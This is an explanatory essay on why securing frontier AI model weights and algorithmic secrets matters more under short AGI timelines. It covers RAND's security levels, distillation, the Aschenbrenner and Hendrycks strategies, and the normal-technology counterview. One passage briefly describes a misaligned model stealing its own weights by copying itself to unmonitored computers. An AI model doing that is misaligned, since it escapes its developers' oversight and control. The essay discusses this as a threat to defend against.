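# Why the security of frontier AI model weights matters more to those who expect AGI soon

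## Model weights, algorithmic secrets and why their value is disputed

AI model weight security is the branch of information security that protects trained AI models from theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file containing them and enough chips can run the model. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend billions of dollars a year on frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. These companies keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access to the models over the internet.

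People who agree on all of this still disagree sharply about how much a theft would matter. Some want the weights, and the methods behind them, guarded like state secrets. Others expect the theft of any one model to change little, because rivals would soon have something as good anyway. Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will match people at intellectual work and how quickly rivals would catch up without stealing anything, rather than about computer security.

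### What there is to steal

A language model's weights are billions of stored numbers. A program converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out random. During training, a program has the model predict fragments of existing text, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this across trillions of fragments. No engineer chooses the weights, so anyone who wants them must either repeat the training or copy the file that contains them.

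Training needs other ingredients, and a company can lose most of them separately. The training data are the text, images and other material the model learns from. The architecture is the structure of the calculation, which engineers fix before training starts. The source code is the software that trains the model and later runs it for customers. Compute, the computing power for training and running models, is the only ingredient nobody can copy.

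The US research organisation RAND supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report concentrates on weights partly because a model's architecture and training data are harder to protect. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they have less exclusive control over it.

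Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better or cheaper models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the work on weights, calls them "algorithmic insights". Its definition includes architectures, training procedures, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running the finished model faster or getting better answers out of it. It excludes common knowledge in the field, weights, raw data and chips. A single training recipe may be in the code, in a design document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs to get it from only one of these.

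Even a general account of what works inside a laboratory can be a secret of this kind. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact the study, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

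### How billions of dollars fit into a file

The phrase "a model that cost billions" fits the whole research effort behind a model, of which the final training run is a modest share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI's database, in which the most expensive single run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending is also growing. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, a broader category,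 at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

Training produces a file of model weights. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes, and *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes about 2 terabytes. A file that size fits on a consumer hard drive and would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

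RAND nevertheless counted size as a point in the defender's favour, since a company can watch for terabytes leaving a data centre, or slow the connection until the transfer takes months. Secrets offer no such handle. Dean ranks a month's most useful research information, takes the top 10 kilobytes, and asks whether a company can stop an attacker from getting more than one of them. A kilobyte is about one paragraph of text. (Dean gives the ratio between the two thefts as about a million to one, but his own figures, 2 terabytes and 1 kilobyte, come to two billion to one.)

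The value of stolen weights depends a good deal on who steals them, because a thief still needs other resources to use them. RAND listed only two: the compute to run the model, and the architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. In 2024 it put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. Someone who wants to put questions to one copy can meet those requirements fairly easily, but a government that wants many thousands of copies working day and night needs data centres full of advanced chips, software that splits the model across them, and engineers who can keep it all running.

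This is even more true of algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights can be used immediately, with no further research, while a stolen method gives the thief the ability to build models and can be useful again in every later one. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of steering a model with people's ratings of its answers. A rival that obtained it before publication would have had no new model to run, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards far more usable. However, a training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and talent to follow it, except as something to sell to a better-equipped buyer. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

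Stolen weights also become outdated as newer models are developed. People on both sides of the argument therefore care about the capability lag, which is how many months a follower is behind the leader. They also care about internal models, which a company uses itself but has not released, because these may be ahead of anything that outsiders can buy or study.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

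Whether model weights are secure depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The later chapter on expert assessments covers how RAND arrived at the levels and what they require.

| Class and level | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the matching security level should achieve |
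|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3 / SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Likely stops syndicates or insiders |
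| OC4 / SL4 | State-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Likely stops most of their standard operations |
| OC5 / SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The wording is weaker for the top level, SL5, which requires only a plausible claim of protection. The budgets also understate the strongest attackers' resources, because they cover the specific operation and leave out infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. An OC4 operation has only ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, but the attacker also has a state's powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and OC5 covers the handful of operations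 that matter most to them.

Dean scores weights and secrets separately, as do Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, because a company's security level can differ between the two. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, from December 2026, places Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

### The dispute as a conditional

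Whether a company should move up that scale depends on a forecast of AI progress, as RAND acknowledged. Its call for immediate investment, well beyond what companies were on course to make, begins "If AI systems rapidly become more capable over the next few years". Readers who doubt that this will happen can accept the whole security analysis and still not think the investment is urgent.

The forecast is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. People with short timelines believe that AGI will probably arrive within a few years. Gradual diffusion is the view that the effects of AI will arrive over decades, as organisations adopt AI, and that many actors will reach similar capabilities during that time.

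The disputed value of model weights depends on how AI capability develops. If a few models become strategic assets within years, changing what a state can do to its rivals, then stealing one could shift the balance of power between states. If capability instead spreads widely and slowly, theft could not do this, because the state that stole the weights would have a comparable model anyway before it could turn them into a lasting advantage.

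The first "if" depends heavily on AI that speeds up AI research. The research multiplier is how many times faster that research goes with a given model's help than without it. Dean argues that a lead in this ability can compound, because the better model helps its owner build the next one sooner. Something like this may have begun. According to AP's (2026) account of METR's assessment, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. That figure measures a change in pace over a year, and more chips or staff could account for part of it, so it is not a research multiplier.

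The second "if" depends on the several ways capabilities can spread without theft. The most obvious is imitation. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that after one developer has shown that something can be done, others can usually do it more cheaply, because chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and know-how spreads. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending supports this. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can repeat the result for much less.

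Some developers give away open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. China has embraced them, which researchers say is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

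Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, passes on part of the original model's ability without access to its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept the technique as legitimate but accuse six Chinese companies of using it to extract what American firms had restricted. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. In testimony to the Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) agreed that distillation helps Chinese developers, but rated several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese scientists and engineers. She also warned that hacking and insiders could give Chinese companies access to American models, algorithmic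 secrets, datasets and hardware designs.

The argument that security matters more if AGI is near combines two separate beliefs, that progress will be fast and that rivals will be slow to catch up. Someone may expect AGI within two years and also expect every serious rival to follow six months later. In that case a theft would gain the thief at most six months, and its importance would depend on what a state could do in that time. Someone else may think AGI is decades off but that the leading company's methods are very hard to rediscover. A theft would then hurt that company badly without affecting the balance of power. The case for state-grade protection is strongest when both beliefs are true.

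The two views lead to different policies. Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors, and guarding weights is an obvious part of it. Resilience means strengthening society's defences so that a capability does less harm once it has spread. Governments can pursue both, but someone who thinks the spread is unavoidable will want most of the effort to go into resilience.

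### Three motives for security

Arguments for guarding models often combine several motives, of which only rivalry between states depends strongly on timelines. The concern is that a theft could let one government catch up with another, or overtake it, at a moment when that matters. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* applies this reasoning to internal models, where a company's lead over the public state of the art is likely to be greatest. The argument loses most of its force without the expectation that some model will soon be decisive.

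The danger of misuse by criminals or terrorists depends on what a model can do. A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts, while a thief with the weights can run the model with no restrictions or monitoring. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the theft is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere, and whether AGI is two years away or thirty. RAND saw no value in securing copies of a model that is already public, and the same reasoning applies, though less strictly, once an open-weight model of equal ability is available. Until then, keeping the weights from criminals and terrorists gives time to develop defences.

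A company that has spent billions on research has reason to keep the results from competitors, even if AI never goes beyond writing software. But this commercial motive justifies only roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, enough to keep out criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Shareholders seem unlikely to pay for protection against a billion-dollar operation by a foreign state, especially when, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn, the two highest levels of protection for secrets are likely to reshape how a company works, including by limiting researchers' travel and communication. Demands for SL5 therefore have to be justified mainly by national security.

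The agencies' advisory on distillation shows how easily commercial and geopolitical motives get mixed. Its evidence is largely commercial: breaches of terms of use, bulk purchases of shared subscriptions, and rivals who save time and money in training. It concludes that the campaigns threaten "U.S. technological leadership", which is a claim about states. The commercial harm would be just as real if AI were an ordinary industry, but the claim about states also assumes that the months the rivals gain will matter to the balance of power.

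## Why theft matters more if AGI is near

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay that made the first full argument for guarding AI like a state secret. He thought American companies were developing their country's most important defence secrets but protecting them no better than an ordinary start-up protects its software.

His argument has five premises: AGI will arrive within years, a few developers will get there well ahead of everyone else, their models will speed up AI research, the faster research will widen their lead, and a thief who copies the right model at the right time will gain that lead through the theft alone. The conclusion depends on all five, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

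### From a stolen file to a lost lead

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought there was a real possibility of AGI within three or four years. Company schedules are now at least as short. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automated AI research, OpenAI expected to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" about nine months after the essay appeared, and a fully automated workforce after about two years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for RAND's top security level, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI may be one or two years from building its own next generation. Companies that need investors have reasons to announce short schedules. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that designs its own successor as neither achieved nor inevitable.

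The second premise, that a few developers will be far ahead, was not true when Aschenbrenner wrote. Researchers had published the main methods, he said, so any company with enough money and chips could build a fairly good model. But the leading companies had stopped publishing, and he expected their private methods to accumulate. He estimated that algorithms became about half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, so the same chips could do roughly three times as much. After four years of perfect secrecy, a company would get as much from its chips as a rival without its methods would get from a hundred times as many. By comparison, he thought US export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers perhaps threefold. The hundredfold figure holds only if rivals discover nothing comparable in those four years, an assumption that people who expect gradual diffusion reject.

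The evidence for the third premise, that AI speeds up AI research, has improved a great deal since 2024. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR spent 11 weeks on internal data about released and unreleased models, compute and staffing records, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

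By contrast, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, found no clear speed-up in long-running public records of algorithmic optimisation, including contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as fast as possible. AI had contributed to some of the records, and the lack of a clear speed-up surprised METR. One possible explanation is that the effect is largest inside companies that have the best models and plenty of chips for experiments. That would fit Aschenbrenner's argument, since a thief would then be stealing something that outsiders lack.

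The fourth premise is that the lead compounds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If they sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would still fit into a year. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation from METR's figures leads to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, within a year. But she adds that researchers use up the easier ideas first, so they need more and more help from AI to keep up the faster pace. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues against this kind of runaway self-improvement.

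Aschenbrenner worried most that China might steal an automated AI researcher just before research accelerated sharply. Even a country that had been far behind could put copies of the model to work immediately, and the American lead would vanish. The main use case for the *SL5 Standard* is a company at a similar point, close to fully automating its research, because such a company gets more of a model's value from using it internally than from selling access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft of weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage".

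In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that stealing a current model such as GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods used to build it. He still wanted companies to start work on weight security, because he expected the necessary hardware and data centres to take years to design and test. He considered protecting algorithmic secrets even more urgent, because he believed companies were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. It is hard to say whether he was right, because successful theft of know-how seldom leaves public evidence.

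Aschenbrenner's historical model was the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly. He had no published figure to check his result against, and the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. But the secrecy helped the Allies only because Bothe got the answer wrong, so the analogy supports secrecy in AI only to the extent that rivals fail to find the same methods themselves.

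### Two strategies from a similar forecast

*Superintelligence Strategy* takes the possibility of rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress very seriously but does not favor state-proof security. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect the superpowers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

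A state that sees a rival rushing to build superintelligence has many ways to stop it. It can spy on the project, bribe or blackmail an insider to corrupt the training data, attack the cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government knows this, none should expect its own attempt to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues also place weight theft on their escalation ladder, on the same rung as covert attacks on training runs.

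Governments cannot count on deterring terrorists or small pariah states, however. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours the attacker, because many viruses have no cure and the software that runs power grids and waterworks can go unpatched for years. They therefore think that if a model can help build weapons of mass destruction, its weights becoming public could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them. Keeping such weights from rogue actors would not work forever, but it would give governments time to build resilience.

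For this purpose they recommend enough security to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They argue that going further would take years of extreme effort and do more harm than good. Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues might also fail the vetting for secret work. If these people had to leave, other countries would gain their skills, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

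Aschenbrenner wanted almost exactly what they reject: data centres cut off from outside networks, intensive vetting, constant monitoring of staff, and researchers working in the kind of sealed rooms governments use for classified material. He thought companies would need the government's help to do this. He accepted that it would slow research down, but reasoned that the United States would be better off working at 90% speed and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and having everything stolen. A company that cares only about beating its American competitors would not accept that slowdown voluntarily.

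The two strategies differ mainly over what happens when a rival superpower gets the model. Aschenbrenner predicted a close race in which neither side has time for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about a large gap, because they expect the state that is behind to attack rather than accept permanent inferiority. They think a sealed American project would look like a bid for dominance and invite sabotage.

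Both views have a weak point. Deterrence works only if a government notices in time that a rival is racing ahead and judges the situation correctly, and governments will have less time to do both if AI research accelerates. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to intervene while the United States extends its lead. Short timelines alone do not justify SL5 unless one also believes that a well-guarded lead makes the world safer than a shared capability does.

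### What a thief would want

Some stolen models would be worth little, which is easy to miss when people talk generally about "handing over the lead". Banerjee's post *Why Steal Model Weights?* goes through the possible motives one by one, while other writers tend to lump them together. The post contains no data, and he describes it as hastily written.

He does not think a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model were unreleased and better value than anything on the market, OpenAI could release its own best model and undercut the thief.

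The weights also wouldn't teach a thief much about how to do AI research. Banerjee thinks they reveal little beyond the architecture. He makes an exception for a model trained on its owner's internal documents, since a thief could extract the secrets by asking the model about them. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets as well.

Selling the file to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee has doubts about this too. A buyer would gain little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, and would have as much trouble as the original thief making money from the model or learning from it.

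Two other motives for theft do not depend on a race between states. A thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief, unlike the developer, has no reputation or business to protect. Activists who believe that AI should be free might also steal the weights to publish them. Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish them, because the owner could recognise its model and the diplomatic damage would be serious. To make the model recognisable, the owner could train it beforehand to react to a secret passphrase, then test the suspect copy with that passphrase.

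A model might also steal its own weights. Banerjee includes the case of an AI that copies itself to computers its developer does not monitor, and the *SL5 Standard* treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. This danger grows as the model becomes more capable, regardless of what rival states do.

Banerjee considers the last target, an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, decidedly valuable to steal. He imagines OpenAI using a future GPT-8 internally to make research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much and overtake its competitors. Without the speedup, he thinks the model might not be worth much more than the others. A state also has reason to save its best methods for such a target, because a company that discovers a theft will tighten its security, and there may be no second chance.

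So most of the strategic value in Banerjee's list comes from one kind of model at one stage of its lifecycle, which is why someone can care little about the theft of today's public models but a great deal about the theft of next year's internal ones.

### When security becomes the first priority

A simple formula makes the role of timelines clearer. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the works above:

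**expected loss = q(V + pS)**

Here q is the chance that a thief gets the model, and p is the chance that the model is strategically decisive while its owner is still ahead. S is what is at stake in that case. V is the model's ordinary value, meaning the harm its theft would do through lost business and misuse if AI is an important but normal technology.

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first would improve AI companies' security and lower q from 30% to 20%. The second would strengthen society's defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, a benefit worth $3 billion. Let V be $5 billion and S be $1 trillion. The security programme is then worth 0.1 × (V + pS).

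| p | Expected loss that better security prevents | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | Resilience |
| 1% | $1.5 billion | Resilience |
| 2.5% | $3 billion | Equal |
| 10% | $10.5 billion | Security |
| 30% | $30.5 billion | Security |

The ranking flips at 2.5%, although neither the thief nor the defences have changed.

p is the chance that progress is fast and rivals are slow, so it is the product of two probabilities. Someone who gives decisive AI a 50% chance and a lasting lead a 5% chance gets 2.5%, as does someone who reverses the two numbers.

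The formula's weakness is that nobody can measure S. If S were ten times larger, the ranking would flip at 0.25%, and anyone who equates S with the survival of free societies will want the strictest security at almost any p. This is a reason to be suspicious of very large values of S, but it doesn't justify setting S to zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues would question how much spending on security lowers q for the most capable thieves. If superpower-proof security is implausible, the spending hardly lowers it, and the programme is worth little however large p and S are. (The chapter on expert assessments discusses whether strong security can be built in time.) Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned about terrorists getting weapons, a harm that belongs in V, which does not depend on who wins a race.

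### Eight months with a stolen model

In the formula, the strategic stake is all or nothing, but a stolen model could also give a thief a partial advantage. Suppose a country is 8 months behind the leader and steals a model with a research multiplier of m. It can use the model during the 8 months it would have needed to build an equally good one. In that time its researchers do 8m months of work instead of 8, a gain of (m − 1) × 8 months.

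With a multiplier of 1.1, the thief gains 0.8 months, which would hardly justify a major intelligence operation. With a multiplier of 3, it gains 16 months, twice its original lag. With Banerjee's example of 5, it would gain 32 months.

METR's findings on Anthropic, the best available measurement, allow a rough estimate of what a thief would gain now. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, m is about 1.8 and the thief gains 6.4 months. METR's lowest and highest estimates give 0.6 and 12 months, so the benefit could be trivial or larger than the whole lag. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which is hardly narrower.

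This extra progress is relative to what the thief would have achieved without the theft. The theft stops the gap with the leader from widening, but it does not put the thief ahead, because the leader is using the same model and will soon have a better one. To overtake the leader, the thief would need more compute or better researchers, or the leader would have to slow down.

A thief with much less compute gains less, and Cotra's analysis suggests how to estimate the difference. New methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. If the two are about equally important, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Working backwards from METR's results, she reasons that if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast, so research labour must have grown four- to ninefold. After allowing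 for ideas already used up, she arrives at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the benefit of their internal models at about twelvefold.

By the same rule, a multiplier of 3 requires nine times the research labour, of which the human staff supply one part and copies of the model the other eight. Assume that the thief has as many researchers as the leader, but that the number of copies it can run shrinks in proportion to its compute:

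| Thief's compute compared with the leader's | Research labour (human staff alone = 1) | Research multiplier | Extra progress in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 3 | 16 months |
| Half | 5 | 2.2 | 9.9 months |
| One fifth | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 months |
| One tenth | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 months |

Even these figures overstate what a thief with fewer chips would gain. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips makes less progress in a month than the leader does, and any chip it uses to run the stolen model is unavailable for experiments. A small group would have difficulty even running the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3, and concludes that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient.

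The discount might be small for China, the country that worries Aschenbrenner. He thought China could eventually build more computing capacity than the United States because it can build power plants faster. In that case, a stolen model could put China ahead. The calculation also leaves out compounding. If the thief uses its first months of faster research to build a model with a higher multiplier, the later months produce more research, and the totals in the table are too low. *AI 2027*, covered in the chapter on scenarios, describes a theft under roughly these conditions.

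### Could better security encourage a race?

Peter Jordan argues that preventing theft can harm others besides the thief. He compares two imaginary worlds. If anybody could steal a trained model, nobody would have much reason to invest in one, and AGI would come only from a group willing to fund it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate all the others, so there would be a huge incentive to hurry. The real world is between the two, and Jordan concludes that each step towards stronger security makes racing more attractive. Security also makes losing worse, since the loser can no longer limit the damage by copying the winner's model.

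Secrecy can also add to the pressure, because a government that cannot see how far its rival has got may assume the worst and speed up. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the superpowers to open their data centres to some form of inspection. They suggest that an AI could examine a site's code and report only whether the project complies with an agreement.

The industry's history is evidence against the first part of Jordan's argument. He believes that state hackers could almost certainly steal models from any of the three largest developers. Yet these companies have kept investing enormous sums, so the threat of theft has evidently not discouraged them much. They earn their money from customers, and they don't lose many customers when a foreign intelligence agency has a copy of a model. Weak security would restrain a race only if the competitors cared mainly about holding a monopoly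 on power. Governments may come to care mainly about that later, but the companies that have built the models so far do not.

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to impose strict security eventually, once it understood what AI could do. If he was right, the remaining choice is when, and acting late may combine the drawbacks of weak and strict security. A rival would already have a model that speeds up research, and all later models would be worth racing to build because they would be well protected.

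Early security could instead preserve a lead that gives the leader time to be cautious. Suppose the leader could build a decisive model in 8 months if it hurried, and its rival would need 20 months without a theft but only 12 with a stolen model. Without the theft, the leader could devote 12 months to testing and negotiation and still finish first, but the theft would reduce that to 4. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months leaves none.

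But a lead only makes caution possible, and whoever holds it may prefer to use it for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. A larger lead should weaken that temptation, but a company whose weights are safe from China still has to worry about domestic competitors, who can catch up without stealing anything. The case for early security is therefore stronger if the leading developers have also agreed, among themselves or with their government, on when to slow down.

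## Why theft of one model may change little if AI spreads gradually

A central point in the opposing view is that competitors can catch up without stealing anything. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to compare AI with major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades.

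Their reason is that a better model changes little by itself. Companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even instant access doesn't remove the delay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

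### Slow adoption does not stop an attacker

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify restrictions on what companies may release. It distinguishes AI's economic effects, which have to wait for adoption, from the danger of misuse, which depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. A hacker can use a model on the day he gets it, without reorganising a company first, so slow adoption by businesses does not protect against cyberattacks.

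Slow adoption affects whether a stolen model would help one country overtake another, but not how much harm a criminal could do with it. Someone can therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument and still be very worried about theft.

### What the argument implies about a stolen model

Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard weight theft as harmless. In 2025 they listed it among the shocks that society should prepare for, along with the release of open-weight models. Anyone who wants to argue that a theft would change little between states has to piece the case together from their other claims and add the last two steps:

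| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI changes an economy over decades, as organisations adopt it | Stated in 2025 |
| A country's power depends heavily on how well it spreads new technology through its economy | Stated in 2025, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding |
| Many organisations know how to build capable models, and states can easily afford to | Stated in 2025 |
| Hostile states can match the best models within months, and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium | Stated in 2026 |
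| A stolen model therefore gives a state a few months' use of one input | Inferred |
| The theft of any one model does little to the balance of power | Inferred |

The economic gain from AI depends on how much workers use it as well as on how good the model is. Suppose, for illustration, that workers use AI in 5% of their hours and are 25% more productive in those hours. The economy gains 1.25%. If a country stole a better model that made workers 30% more productive in those hours, the gain would rise to 1.5%, but the extra gain would last only the few months until the country had an equally good model of its own. If workers instead used the old model in 10% of their hours, the gain would be 2.5%, and it would last.

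Some companies make a similar argument about national leadership. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August says that the world will judge American leadership "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether AI reaches every sector. Microsoft rents out the computing power that such models run on, so it has a commercial interest in their spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their 2025 analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and has dynamics of its own. Their account of national power is about economies, so it can support the claim that a theft won't make China richer than the United States. It is much less useful for judging what an intelligence agency or an army could do with a stolen model.

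### The comparison with uranium

Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to replace. AI developers need no such material, and the core methods are public. A government that tried to keep AI capabilities from spreading would have to contend with the constant weakening of its controls.

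In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner extends the comparison by supposing that building a bomb took less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is like this because the cost of reproducing any given ability drops quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

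But the uranium comparison works only for a fixed level of ability. A government that fears a model able to help a novice attack the power grid has to keep that ability from everyone, which gets harder every year. Governments that care who builds the most advanced AI are watching the frontier, where costs are rising and few organisations can compete, and Toner says her argument does not apply there. The comparison therefore supports the claim that terrorists will eventually get dangerous models better than it supports the claim that a rival state gains nothing by stealing the best one.

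Toner also gives a reason to guard weights that doesn't depend on keeping them secret forever. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. If the first model that can help make a weapon appears two years before an open-weight equivalent, defenders have two years to improve screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Someone who steals the weights and publishes them in the first month cuts that time to one month. Toner supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer. She says her view is close to that of people who use the word "nonproliferation" but mainly want to delay open releases, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time.

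### Why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If weights leak, or someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails for everyone at once, and a society that relied on it will have prepared few other defenses. They also expect strict controls to leave a few companies supplying most models. Many applications would then share the same weaknesses, much as worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that some safety research needs.

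Resilience works whether an attacker stole a model, downloaded one or built one. In cybersecurity it means paying people to report flaws and using AI to test the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids as well as technology companies. In biosecurity it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who use no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made the related argument that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given amount of spread will do. The paper presents this as a complement to controls, a more moderate position than rejecting nonproliferation.

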